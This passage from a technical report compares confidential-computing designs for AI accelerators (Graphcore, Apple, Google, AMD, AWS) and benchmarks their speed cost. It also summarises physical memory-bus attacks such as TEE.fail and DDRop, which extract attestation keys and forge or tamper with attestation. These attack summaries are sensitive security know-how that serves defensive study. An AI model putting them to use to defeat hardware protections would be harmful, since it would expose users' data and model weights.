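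With ITX, the host's CPU needs no TEE because the compiler decides in advance what every core does at each step, including when it reads data. A hostile host can stop the job but cannot change what the chip computes. A GPU depends on a driver that issues commands throughout the job, and that driver needs a protected place to run.

The parties have to trust the compiler. If they distrust each other, each can review the source code, compile it and confirm that the result matches the job in the report. They also have to prepare all their data before uploading it, which is easier for training than for a chat service. Each encryption engine holds only 16 keys, enough for a few fixed users. Vaswani and colleagues suggest that a service with many changing users could add a trusted front end on a CPU to collect requests and re-encrypt them under fewer keys. This requires a CPU TEE again, though a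 small one that can run on a different machine from the accelerator.

The design is weak where several chips work together because traffic between them is unencrypted. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, lists tampering with these links as an attack that ITX does not stop. It also lists a more serious attack, in which someone taps the board between the CCU and the accelerator and retrieves the encryption keys. The proposed remedy for a later generation is to move the root of trust onto the chip and add encryption engines to the links.

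The prototype used only one of the two accelerators on its board, so jobs that span several chips were not tested. It also lacked the final check that the loaded program matches the job, and it could not securely resume from a checkpoint. On the largest network tested, training took 1,123 seconds with protection and 1,089 without, a difference of 3%. The smallest network lost 58%, nearly all of it to one-time setup, which would hardly matter in a run of several weeks.

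These results are encouraging for a model that fits on one chip. A trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would need about 1,100 of these chips to hold its weights in on-chip memory, so it would depend heavily on the links that the prototype left unprotected.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to process requests too demanding for an iPhone. It originally ran only on servers with Apple's own chips. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets two requirements that go beyond ordinary confidential computing. Apple's staff must have no privileged access to a running server, even during a serious outage. An attacker also must not be able to target one user's data without attempting to compromise the whole system.

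The root of trust in Apple's Private Cloud Compute is the Secure Enclave, a security processor that iPhones also have. The user's device checks a server's attestation and accepts the server only if it runs software that Apple has approved. Apple publishes the binaries, so researchers can examine the programs that handle users' requests.

When several servers (Apple calls them nodes) handle a request, the phone does not have to check them all. One node validates the others' attestations for the phone, which can rely on the result because it has already verified the software that does the checking. Apple calls this transitive trust in the contents list of its security guide, as reproduced by ConductAtlas. However, if an attacker took over the node doing the checking, it could pass the request to an unverified machine without the phone detecting it. The nodes also have to encrypt what they send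 each other, because a valid attestation does not protect data on the cable between them.

Apple's attestation gives users only a limited guarantee, according to Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), because Apple effectively owns the keys. Apple also designs the chips, runs the data centres and writes the phone software that performs the check. A user who distrusts Apple therefore gets little independent assurance from the hardware. The published binaries are more useful to that user because they give outsiders a chance to catch Apple approving a program that leaks data.

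In June 2026, Apple extended the service to Google's data centres. The servers there combine Intel CPUs with TDX, Google's Titan security chip and NVIDIA GPUs, which Shaik (2026), in *Apple Just Made the Case for Confidential AI*, identifies as Blackwell models. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes several additions to a standard confidential VM:

- If a compromised component could leak user data, the attestation of its software relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Stealing one vendor's signing key would therefore not be enough to fake it.
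- An append-only ledger lists all the Google hardware in the service. This is a working version of the fixed machine list that could keep a 129th server out of the example cluster.
- The host's software counts as part of the trusted computing base, and Apple applies its rules on publication and privileged access to it. This adds a defence against side-channel attacks from the host.
- The keys that a server's attestation vouches for stay in a separate confidential VM, isolated from outside input, so a bug in the software that reads requests should not expose them.

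This arrangement is stronger than the original in one respect, because Apple no longer makes all the hardware that attests to the service. Apple still decides which software its phones accept. At the announcement, Apple expected to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview and release a detailed guide later in 2026. The announcement does not cover requests that span several GPUs. Blackwell GPUs can encrypt NVLink traffic, but that does not prove that Apple uses several GPUs per request or turns the encryption on.

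Besides the binaries, Apple promised research tools and access to live nodes in a research mode through its bug bounty programme. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), a standard-format audit report for service companies, covers the period from May 2025 to April 2026 and examines the controls over the system that provisions nodes. It provides evidence about Apple's internal procedures, whereas the binaries and live nodes let researchers test the software directly.

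### Google's Private AI Compute

Google launched a similar service in November 2025 that runs its Gemini models on tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's own AI chips. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes how a request reaches the TPUs. A relay run by another company first hides the phone's network address, and an anonymous token replaces the user's identity. The phone then opens an encrypted session with a front-end server, which runs in a confidential VM on an AMD CPU. From there, the request travels over encrypted connections to the TPU servers.

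Google's CPU servers use AMD's standard hardware isolation. For the TPUs, Google uses what it calls a hardened platform, with security "comparable to a typical TEE". The platform runs only attested software, and nobody can open a command line on it. This protection seems to come mainly from locking down the host. Google has not described a barrier inside the TPU that would keep working if the host were hostile, as NVIDIA's firewall is meant to.

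The phone verifies the front-end server but not the TPUs. Google's infrastructure checks each server's attestation, which is anchored in a Titan chip, against reference values that Google keeps internally. A server that passes receives a secret key, and the phone communicates only with servers that can prove they have it. The front end and the servers behind it then authenticate each other, so trust passes from one machine to the next much as it does at Apple.

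Google encrypts traffic between servers, but its paper does not cover the direct links between TPUs. If these links carry plaintext, the user has to trust Google's physical security, which the paper lists as a protection.

Outsiders can inspect less of Google's system than of Apple's. Google publishes a hash of each application binary before it handles any requests, so anyone can tell from the hashes that the software has changed, but not what it does. For later releases, Google plans to let experts inspect the attestation evidence and confirm that it contains only approved binaries. Google says this is meant to reduce the threat of "undiscoverable modification", so it accepts that the first release leaves this gap.

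Google gave outside auditors its binaries and source code. NCC Group (2025) reports that ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the project, including 15 on the public report. They examined the overall architecture, the front end, the encrypted channels and the TPU platform. The review excluded AMD's confidential computing platform and the phone apps that use the service. The consultants worked remotely, so their review is better evidence about the design and code than about whether someone in the data centre could tap a TPU.

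### AMD's Instinct accelerators and Helios racks

On 23 July 2026, AMD launched the MI455X, a GPU designed for its 72-GPU Helios rack. ITPro's *AMD Advancing AI 2026* (2026) reports that Helios has entered production. A white paper from AMD lists a root of trust in the GPU, support for a TEE with trusted I/O, and circuits that can encrypt traffic between GPUs with 256-bit AES-GCM. A July brochure from AMD (2026) adds device-level attestation, memory encryption and "universal link encryption". But the white paper describes the encryption between GPUs as optional, so a customer would need an attestation report that shows whether it is on. It is also unclear whether "memory encryption" covers the GPU's HBM, which NVIDIA appears to leave in plaintext on its own GPUs.

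Operators can divide a Helios rack into virtual pods of 4 to 72 GPUs. According to the white paper, a VM's protected domain extends automatically to all the GPUs it uses. But each tray has four GPUs and its own CPU, so a pod of more than four GPUs needs several separately booted systems to cooperate, as in NVIDIA's racks. AMD does not explain in these documents how the trays would share keys.

AMD's CPUs implement trusted I/O through TDISP, a standard for PCIe devices. But Helios connects each GPU to its CPU over Infinity Fabric, AMD's own link, and the white paper does not explain how trusted I/O works there. The rack's EPYC 9006 CPUs have Caliptra, the open root of trust, built in, but AMD does not mention it for the GPU.

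AMD's documents are vaguer about the previous generation. AMD (2026) markets the MI350P, a GPU card for ordinary servers, for confidential AI when paired with EPYC 9005 CPUs. The brochure describes secure boot and attestation of the GPU's identity but doesn't specify whether the GPU is inside the TEE. If only the CPU's VM is protected, the host might still be able to read the model once it reaches the GPU.

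AMD therefore advertises most of the parts needed for a confidential rack. These documents do not include a procedure for attesting the rack, reference values to check the results against, or tested configurations. NVIDIA publishes all three for eight-GPU servers.

### AWS Trainium and Nitro

Amazon Web Services (AWS) designs its Trainium accelerators and Nitro, the system that runs its servers. Nitro moves networking, storage and management onto dedicated cards and is meant to prevent AWS staff from logging in and reading a customer's memory. AWS also signs attestation documents for Nitro Enclaves, isolated VMs that customers can create on a server's CPU.

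Neither feature shows whether Trainium is protected. A customer would also need to know whether the accelerator has its own identity key, whether a signed report covers its firmware, and whether the links between accelerators are encrypted. We don't know the answers, but that isn't evidence that AWS lacks these protections.

### Who vouches for the isolation?

A customer can attest a machine independently of its operator only if the signed evidence reaches the customer and the operator does not control the signing key. NVIDIA's GPUs meet both conditions in a rented data centre, and Graphcore's design would too. Apple's original service and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves meet only the first condition, because each company operates the servers and controls the keys. On Google's TPUs, the evidence stays inside Google, and the user's phone can verify only that Google has issued a key. Among the private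 AI clouds, Apple's servers at Google come closest to independent attestation, because Google operates them but Intel and NVIDIA vouch for much of the hardware.

Isolation that only the operator vouches for can still stop a rogue employee from reading prompts, and an audit gives some reason to believe it works. But it cannot protect users from the operator itself, or from a government that compels the operator to change the system. Google runs its own models on its own chips, so it does not need to hide the weights from the operator. A developer that sends its weights to another company's data centre does need to hide them, and should insist on evidence it can check itself.

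| System | Root of trust | Encrypted links | Largest attestable unit | Outside inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA eight-GPU servers | A key in each GPU, plus the CPU maker's | CPU to GPU. Between GPUs only on Blackwell | Eight GPUs, with four switches on Hopper | Open kernel drivers and verifier, closed firmware, academic analysis |
| Graphcore ITX (prototype) | A separate chip on the board | Host to accelerator only | One board by design, one accelerator in tests | Published architecture. Independent testing unknown |
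| Apple, on its own chips | Apple's Secure Enclave | Phone to node. Between nodes unknown | One node directly, others through transitive trust | Published binaries, research access, audit of provisioning |
| Apple, at Google | At least two vendors for critical components | Phone to service. Between GPUs unknown | Unknown | Binaries and research access promised |
| Google Private AI Compute | Titan, plus AMD's CPU hardware | Phone to front end, and between servers. Between TPUs unknown | The front end. Only Google checks the TPU servers | Published hashes, NCC Group audit |
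| AMD Helios | A root of trust in each GPU | Optional between GPUs. CPU to GPU unknown | One GPU, according to AMD. Whole rack unknown | Unknown |
| AWS Trainium with Nitro | Nitro for the server. Trainium unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

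## How much speed does the protection cost?

On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, well-tuned software for running a language model usually loses a few percent of its speed in confidential mode. Untuned software can lose more than half, and training on eight GPUs loses roughly 10% to 32%. The arithmetic is almost unaffected. In *The Serialized Bridge*, a study from Phala, Yin and Wang (2026) found that a large matrix multiplication on a B300 ran at 99.8% of its normal speed. The losses come from sending commands and data between the CPU and the GPU, and from exchanging results between GPUs.

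Some studies report the slowdown as added time and others as lost throughput, which gives different percentages for the same slowdown. If each token takes 50% longer, the server produces 33% fewer tokens per second, and if each takes 118% longer, it produces 54% fewer.

### Two studies of Blackwell servers

Two companies that work on confidential AI each published detailed speed measurements in June 2026. The B200 study, which supplied the transfer rate for the 40-gigabyte cache example, used a server with eight B200s. In the other study, Verma and Drean tested eight B300s and, for comparison, eight H200s from the Hopper generation. Both studies ran the same work with and without protection. The protected runs used an Intel TDX confidential VM as well as the GPU's confidential mode, so the results include the slowdown from both. Both companies would benefit from reporting small losses, which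 makes the large losses they report more believable.

The B200 study ran its main serving test five times per mode in each of two sessions on eight GPUs, and found losses of 3.6% and 2.8%. Most of its other results come from single runs, which it estimates are accurate to about two percentage points. Two single runs of the main test gave losses of 4.8% and 1.1%, so small differences between its other results mean little. Verma and Drean generally ran each serving test once per mode. They also did one training run per mode and took the median speed, typically over 80 to 100 steps.

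The results depend heavily on the inference engine, the program that groups users' requests into batches and runs them on the GPU. The two studies tested the open-source engines SGLang, TensorRT-LLM and vLLM. A "tuned" engine is one that has been adapted to confidential mode.

| Workload | B200 study | Verma and Drean |
|---|---|---|
| Serving with a tuned engine | About 1.5% lost throughput on four GPUs and 3% on eight, but up to about 14% for short answers | About 1% added time per token at best |
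| Serving with an untuned engine | 34% to 39% lost throughput on one GPU | 30% to 118% added time per token |
| Training on eight GPUs | 11% to 13% added time, and 24% in one run with 8-bit numbers | 18% to 32% lost throughput |

The studies tested different workloads, so their results conflict less than they appear to in the table. The main B200 test ran MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters, and served 32 requests at a time, with 1,024-token prompts and 2,048-token answers. The 118% figure is for a single short request to Kimi K2.6, which was split across eight B300s and ran on an untuned version of vLLM.

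### What a launch costs

A model runs on the GPU as a long series of small programs called kernels, and the CPU has to launch each one. In confidential mode, launch commands take the encrypted route through shared memory. On a B300, Verma and Drean found that a launch took 26 microseconds instead of 7.4. When the CPU also waited for the result, it took 55 microseconds instead of 14. Most of the extra time went into preparation before the encryption, and little into the encryption. Launches on Hopper took only about twice as long as normal. On Blackwell, the overhead doubled when the server switched from single-GPU to multi-GPU mode, which Verma and Drean could not explain.

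The B200 study uses a simple model of this slowdown. In each step, the engine generates one more token for every request in the batch. The added time per step is the number of submissions (commands that start work on the GPU) multiplied by the added time per submission.

The study tested the model with vLLM on a single B200, running Qwen3.5-9B with a batch of eight requests. Without protection, the GPU produced 1,772 tokens per second, so a step that produced eight tokens took 4.51 milliseconds. Each step had about 185 launches, and confidential mode added 12.25 microseconds to each:

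185 × 12.25 microseconds = 2.27 milliseconds

4.51 + 2.27 = 6.78 milliseconds

At eight tokens every 6.78 milliseconds, the GPU should produce 1,180 tokens per second, and the measured rate was 1,179. This match is weaker evidence than it appears, because the study calculated the figure of 185 from the measured slowdown. The study also reports that vLLM submits each step in 185 pieces, so the result is a useful consistency check for one model on one GPU.

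A larger batch makes each step longer without adding many launches. If the step took 15 milliseconds, the same 2.27 milliseconds would add only 15%. In Verma and Drean's tests of Kimi K2.6, the added time per token fell from 118% for one request with a short prompt to 49% for 32 requests with long prompts. Longer requests also reduced the throughput loss for Gemma 4 31B on a single B300, from 22% with prompts and answers of 128 tokens each to 11% with 8,192-token prompts and 512-token answers.

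### How CUDA graphs remove most of it

A CUDA graph is a recorded sequence of launches that the CPU can replay with a single command. In the B200 study's synthetic test, a step recorded as one graph took only 4% longer with confidential mode on than with it off.

The 185 launches in the example remain even though vLLM already uses graphs, because it splits the recording at every attention layer, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. With graphs turned off, the same model produced 127 tokens per second in confidential mode and 246 without it. For a batch of eight, that is an extra 30 milliseconds per step, or about 2,500 launches at 12.25 microseconds each. Graphs therefore remove more than 90% of the added launch time. If an engine could submit the whole step in five pieces, the remaining delay would be about 0.06 milliseconds, or 1.4% of the original step.

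Recording everything is difficult because a graph works only for inputs of a fixed size, while prompts vary in length. SGLang's *Piecewise CUDA Graph* describes a compromise that SGLang now uses by default. The engine records each piece of the model for several set lengths, then pads a prompt to the nearest one. LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026) describes a newer option that captures prompt processing as one full graph. These methods also speed up ordinary servers, but they save more time in confidential mode because each launch takes longer there.

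### Copies that block the scheduler

After each step, the engine copies the chosen tokens from the GPU back to the CPU, only about 512 bytes for 128 requests. On an ordinary server, the engine's scheduler starts the copy and prepares the next step while the GPU is still working. In confidential mode, the scheduler has to wait until the data has passed through the bounce buffer, so the GPU finishes its work and sits idle until it receives the next step.

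The B200 study measured the effect with an untuned version of SGLang running Qwen3-8B on one GPU. At 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second, a loss of 39%. The share of time the GPU was busy fell from 74% to 57%, and its power use fell from 687 to 543 watts. Nemotron-3-Super-120B lost only 2% to 3% on the same hardware because its design already requires each step to wait for the previous one, which left no overlap for confidential mode to remove.

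Moving the copy to a separate worker thread solves this, because that thread can wait without holding up the scheduler. With this and other patches, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on one B200 lost almost no speed at any load from one to 32 requests. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%. Verma and Drean credit the same change for much of the advantage that tuned versions of TensorRT-LLM and SGLang have over vLLM.

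Yin and Wang also blame blocking copies, but they reject launches as an explanation. They profiled vLLM on one B300 with 128 requests, where confidential mode cut throughput by 26%. Small copies to the GPU took 1,389 microseconds each instead of 32. vLLM made six of these copies per step, so they account for about 8.1 of the 8.7 milliseconds added to each step. At most about 0.6 milliseconds remains for launch costs, compared with 2.27 milliseconds in the B200 example.

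Both findings could be correct. With 128 requests, each kernel runs for longer, so the CPU can probably prepare the next launches while the GPU is busy. With eight requests, the GPU finishes its queued work sooner and has to wait for the delayed launches.

Yin and Wang then turned off the vLLM setting that overlaps copies with the next step, which raised throughput in confidential mode from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. With the setting off in both modes, confidential mode was about 1% slower. But the setting normally speeds vLLM up, and an unprotected B300 reached 4,522 tokens per second with it on. Turning it off therefore recovered 57% of the throughput lost to confidential mode. A worker-thread patch recovered more, but Yin and Wang lost access to the B300 before they could repeat that test. Like Verma and Drean's, their results are mostly from single runs.

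Faster GPUs make these delays relatively larger. The same software lost about 10% on an RTX PRO 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300. Speculative decoding, in which the engine predicts several tokens ahead and checks them together, can also increase the overhead because it needs more exchanges between the CPU and GPU. Verma and Drean found that it raised the overhead on a single Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%.

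### Moving models and cached state

The losses are larger when a service regularly moves weights or cached results between CPU and GPU memory. On a B300, one CUDA context (a program's working session on the GPU) could send data at 55.5 gigabytes per second without protection and 11.3 with it. Yin and Wang found that adding contexts increased the protected transfer speed, but adding parallel queues within a context did not. They used multiple contexts to load GPT-OSS-120B, a 59-gibibyte model, faster. vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds in confidential mode, and their version, which prepared eight contexts in advance, took 8.4 seconds.

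Programmers usually speed up transfers between CPU and GPU by using pinned memory, but in confidential mode this can make them slower. On the B300 that Verma and Drean tested, confidential mode cut transfer speeds from 55.7 gigabytes per second to between 4 and 11 with pinned memory, and from 19.2 to 15 with ordinary memory.

When a service keeps old conversations in CPU memory, restoring one delays the next answer. In Yin and Wang's test, the time to the first token rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds in confidential mode. Turning off vLLM's overlap setting cut it to 413 milliseconds.

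Confidential mode also slows down swapping whole models. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, tested an H100 that had to switch between several models. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher without protection, so confidential mode reduced it by 31% to 41%. *PipeLLM* (2024) proposes reducing this kind of delay by predicting which data the GPU will need next and encrypting it in advance. A service that keeps its model and active conversations in GPU memory avoids most of the slowdown.

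### Is link encryption to blame?

The B200 study attributes the remaining slowdown on several GPUs to NVLink encryption. On four B200s, transfers by the copy engines lost 11% to 12% of their bandwidth, and transfers by the compute cores lost 18%. In tests with NVIDIA's communication library, the speed of an all-reduce fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, and the speed of an all-to-all, in which every GPU sends different data to every other GPU, fell from 149 to 130. The study reports both losses as 10%, but its figures give 16% and 13%.

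Its serving results are consistent with a slowdown that grows with the amount of data. Processing a prompt requires large all-reduces, while generating each token requires only small ones. In one series of tests on eight GPUs, confidential mode reduced throughput by 14.4% for 256-token answers and by 1.1% for 2,048-token answers.

Verma and Drean found another kind of slowdown, a delay in each exchange between GPUs. For messages of up to one megabyte, the delay was 10 to 15 microseconds on Blackwell and 9 to 13 on Hopper. Hopper sends NVLink traffic in plaintext, so encryption cannot explain most of the delay. They suspect that the GPU's secure firmware does extra preparation for each exchange, but they could not check because the firmware is closed.

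The studies' measurements of the slowdown agree more closely than their explanations for it. In the B200 study, the median time for a short write to another GPU rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds, an increase of 10.8 microseconds, which is within the range Verma and Drean found. Their Hopper comparison is strong evidence that encryption does not cause the delay for small messages. The cause is less clear for large transfers, where Blackwell kept 89% of its bandwidth and Hopper kept 94%. Encryption might account for the difference between the two, but it cannot explain Hopper's loss. Losing multicast may slow some all-reduces on Blackwell further.

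The B200 study also supports its explanation by reporting that its GPUs were busier in confidential mode even though they produced less, which it interprets as a sign that they were encrypting traffic. This is weak evidence, because a GPU normally counts as busy whenever a kernel is running, even if the kernel is waiting for data from another GPU.

One result in the same study fits neither explanation well. With one request at a time on eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 ran 2% faster in confidential mode, a difference within the noise. If a model has 60 layers with two all-reduces in each, an extra 10 microseconds per all-reduce would add 1.2 milliseconds per token, or about 20% of the roughly 5.8 milliseconds that MiniMax-M2.7 needed without protection. The tuned engine used its own all-reduce routine instead of the one in NVIDIA's library, and this may avoid most of the delay. If so, better software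 could reduce a delay that Verma and Drean consider hard to fix in software.

### Splitting a model across fewer GPUs

Splitting a model across more GPUs with tensor parallelism requires more exchanges per token, so confidential mode tends to cause a larger slowdown. Verma and Drean compared two ways of running Kimi K2.6 on untuned vLLM.

| Load | Speed kept on four GPUs | Speed kept on eight GPUs |
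|---|---|---|
| 1 request | 59% | 46% |
| 4 requests | 64% | 43% |
| 128 requests | 73% | 68% |

The B200 study, which used a tuned engine, found the same pattern with much smaller losses. Four GPUs lost 1.5% and delivered 94% of the throughput of eight. An operator with a full server could therefore get more throughput by running two copies of MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs each. Even without confidential mode, the two copies would total about 4,860 tokens per second at 32 requests each, based on the study's figures, compared with 4,170 when all eight GPUs handled 64 requests together.

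The study also recommends avoiding tensor parallelism for long prompts. With the attention layers of MiniMax-M2.7 split across two GPUs, the loss grew from 9% with 4,000-token prompts to 14.5% with 32,000-token prompts. For a larger Qwen model without this split, the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9%. The two models differ and ran on different numbers of GPUs, so these results don't isolate the effect of the split. In another test, MiniMax-M2.7 used tensor parallelism across eight GPUs and had no measurable loss with 32,000-token prompts, although the answers were longer. Operators should test their own mix of prompt and answer lengths before changing how they split a model.

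### Training

In the B200 study, a 41-billion-parameter model trained on eight GPUs with bf16, a 16-bit number format. Confidential mode increased the measured time from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, or 13%, which reduced throughput by about 12%. A mixture-of-experts model of similar size took 11% longer, which reduced throughput by about 10%.

Protection slowed the 41-billion-parameter model more with FP8, an 8-bit format, raising the time from 14.5 to 18 seconds, or 24%. FP8 makes the arithmetic faster but doesn't shrink all the traffic between GPUs, so communication takes up more of each step. In this test, FP8 was slower than bf16 even without protection.

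Verma and Drean measured fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to new data. They compared full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, to LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added weights.

| Model and server | Throughput lost, all weights | Throughput lost, LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B on eight H200s | 18.0% | 32.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B on eight B300s | 21.0% | 29.7% |

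LoRA needs less arithmetic per step but nearly as many launches and as much coordination, so fixed overhead takes up a larger share of the time. The H200 results also make it unlikely that link encryption is the main cause of the slowdown in these runs, since Hopper doesn't encrypt its links. The B200 study attributes its own training slowdown entirely to encrypted exchanges between GPUs. The two studies used different training software and models, so the larger slowdowns in Verma and Drean's tests may come from less efficient launches, though neither study tested this directly.

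### NVIDIA's 98% claim

NVIDIA advertises that confidential computing on Blackwell runs at 98% of normal performance. Its supporting benchmark ran Qwen3.5-397B on a B300 system with a patched version of SGLang. Across 14 combinations of load and prompt length, throughput fell by between 1.0% and 7.5%. Only two of the 14 results reached 98%, and the average loss was 3.9%, so 96% would be a fairer summary.

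NVIDIA's figures are similar to the B200 study's results for tuned engines, which makes them credible for this kind of setup. NVIDIA lists time to first token among the metrics it collected but leaves it out of the published table. A customer who installs an ordinary release of the same software may see much larger losses.

The slowdown depends heavily on the serving software. In *An Empirical Study of LLM Serving in Confidential GPUs*, Park and Thans (2026) found that vLLM lost 1% to 13% of its throughput and SGLang lost 3% to 66%. That reverses the ranking in Verma and Drean's tests, where NVIDIA had tuned SGLang and nobody had tuned vLLM. Park and Thans also found that when requests arrived over time, queueing often made total waiting time rise by twice the percentage that throughput fell. An operator who plans capacity from throughput figures alone could therefore underestimate how long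 users will wait.

### Earlier results from Hopper

The first studies of confidential mode on Hopper GPUs found little loss of speed. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) reports a loss of less than 7% for typical language-model requests. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B on one H100 and measured losses between 4.4% and 7.5%, which shrank as batches and prompts grew. These tests kept one model on one GPU, so they involved no model swapping or traffic between GPUs.

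The more recent *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found larger losses on a single H100 in a rented Google Cloud server. At the highest load, with each new request sent as soon as an earlier one finished, Mistral-7B lost about 14% of its throughput and Qwen3-30B-A3B lost about 17%. The Qwen model also reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode, instead of 40.

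Their other headline figures include throughput losses of 17.7% for Mistral and 21.1% for Qwen in a second test, but they divided the difference by the slower, protected speed. Dividing by the unprotected speed gives 15.0% and 17.5%. They also sent Mistral ten requests per second, although it had completed at most 1.54 per second in the first test, so the reported 22% increase in its time to first token probably reflects a growing queue more than the time needed to process a prompt.

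For distributed training, the largest slowdowns come from an emulation. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote their own GPU programs to encrypt traffic between GPUs because NVIDIA had not yet released drivers for several confidential GPUs in one VM. On four GPUs, a training step took 8.7 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019.

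The slowdown came from the number of separate encryption and decryption operations. In a ring all-reduce over n GPUs, each GPU encrypts and sends 2(n − 1) messages and receives and decrypts the same number, for a total of 4(n − 1) operations. GPT-2 XL needed 142 all-reduces per training step, so on four GPUs, each GPU performed 142 × 4 × 3 = 1,704 operations per step. Combining the data into fewer, larger messages reduced the slowdown from 41.6 times to about three times.

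These numbers do not describe any product NVIDIA sells, because neither Hopper's eight-GPU mode nor Blackwell's encrypts the links in software. Lee and colleagues checked their emulation against a single real H100, so the check did not cover traffic between GPUs. Their work is still useful for showing how much software encryption on every link would slow the system. Larger messages should also reduce the slowdown wherever each exchange has a fixed delay.

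### Jobs that span several servers

Neither June study measured a job running across several servers, and no public benchmark of one seems to exist. Yin and Wang leave networking between servers to future work, and Lee and colleagues only discuss it. The cloud provider Verda, which rents confidential B200 and B300 servers, describes multi-server training as a hard problem that the industry is still solving and lists it on its roadmap.

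The available figures are for data transfers, which must go through the CPU because confidential mode blocks direct RDMA. Chrapek and colleagues, citing another study, put the limit on transfers between single-GPU confidential VMs at 3 gigabytes per second, compared with 40 without protection. This limit is lower than the 10 gigabytes per second assumed in the earlier cache and gradient examples.

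A badly configured system could be far slower. When Yin and Wang turned off NVLink on their B300 server, NVIDIA's communication library fell back to ordinary network software and moved only about 10 megabytes per second. At that rate, sending the 40-gigabyte cache would take 67 minutes. The test used only one server, and an operator could probably do much better with software written for the purpose. But we can't predict from losses of a few percent on eight GPUs how a confidential training run would perform on a thousand.

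## Can an operator with physical access defeat the protection?

An operator with physical access can defeat the protection on current Intel and AMD servers. TEE.fail, published in October 2025 by researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company called van Schaik, uses an interposer on the memory bus to steal the key that signs a CPU's attestation quotes. With a stolen key, the researchers ran GPU work on an unprotected machine that still passed NVIDIA's attestation. Another team followed in September 2026 with a cheaper device that can also change what the CPU reads from memory. Neither attack touches the GPU, but both undermine the CPU whose attestation is used to establish trust in the GPU.

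### Tweezers and second-hand equipment

The equipment needed to listen to a server's memory bus has become much cheaper. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that the addresses on the bus are unencrypted and reveal which parts of memory a program is using. Estimates from that period put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000. For *TEE.fail*, presented as a poster at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with tweezers, a soldering iron and parts from second-hand marketplaces. It was the first such attack on DDR5, the type of memory in today's servers.

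The attack requires control of the host's operating system and access to the memory slots, and an operator has both. The team extracted the Provisioning Certification Key from Intel machines whose attestation status was fully up to date. This key certifies the keys that sign quotes for TDX and for SGX, Intel's older TEE for single programs. Anyone who has it can sign a quote with any measurements, on any computer.

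TEE.fail was less damaging to AMD than to Intel because it did not yield AMD's attestation key, which, unlike Intel's, is not held in main memory. But it did extract a signing key from ordinary cryptographic software inside a confidential VM on a Zen 5 processor. This generation has a feature that hides a VM's ciphertext from the hypervisor, but it does not stop someone from reading it off the memory bus. The session keys for a GPU are held in the same kind of VM memory, although TEE.fail did not report extracting any.

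### Why repeated ciphertext leaks

On the PCIe link, every message has its own count, so the same text encrypts differently each time. CPU memory encryption has no such count. Intel uses a method called AES-XTS, which encrypts each 16-byte block P as

C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

where T depends only on a secret key and the block's address in memory. If a program writes the same 16 bytes to the same address twice, the ciphertext is the same both times. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption.

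Suppose a program keeps a patient's test result at a fixed address, as a padded "positive" or "negative". Only two ciphertexts can appear there. An observer who learns the true result once can recognise it every time after that, without decrypting anything.

A random 256-bit key has too many possible values to recognise in this way, but signing software processes its secret number a few bits at a time, and at each step it reads one of a small set of precomputed values. An observer can tell from repeated ciphertexts which value it read, and so work out those bits. Writing the code to take the same time whatever the key, a long-standing practice, doesn't prevent this, because the observer is comparing the encrypted data rather than timings. Chuang and colleagues recovered Intel's key by watching a single signing operation.

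### Old data that still decrypts

Server memory encryption also lacks freshness, the assurance that a memory location holds the latest value written to it. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares the memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates. If a VM replaces "access granted" with "access revoked" and the second write never reaches the memory module, the CPU later reads "access granted", which still decrypts correctly. A tag stored beside the data would not catch this, because the old tag matches the old data.

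DDRop makes writes disappear in this way. On Intel TDX, the researchers used it to give a VM they controlled access to any address in the server's memory. They then switched a victim's VM into debug mode, copied its memory as plaintext and put everything back, so the victim's attestation showed no sign of the change. Without a stolen key, they could also overwrite their own VM's launch measurement, after which the CPU signed a genuine report with a false hash in it. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls it the first attack of its kind to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

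Two earlier attacks, BadRAM and Battering RAM, got at old data another way, through aliasing, in which two addresses lead to the same place in memory. In BadRAM, a memory module reports a false size. The Record's *BadRAM* quotes one of the researchers, David Oswald, as saying that AMD's whole design assumes aliasing cannot happen. Intel and AMD responded by adding checks at server startup. Battering RAM evades them with an interposer that behaves normally at startup and misdirects addresses later. WireTap, the forerunner of TEE.fail, only observes memory traffic. Its authors told The Hacker News (2025) that WireTap mainly breaks secrecy and Battering RAM mainly breaks integrity.

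| Attack | Memory | Physical access and cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | DDR4 or DDR5 | One-time access to a memory module, about $10 | Access to encrypted SEV-SNP memory, and false attestation |
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | DDR4 | An interposer for under €50 | Reading and writing of SGX memory, and a breach of SEV-SNP |
| WireTap (October 2025) | DDR4 | A listening interposer for under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key |
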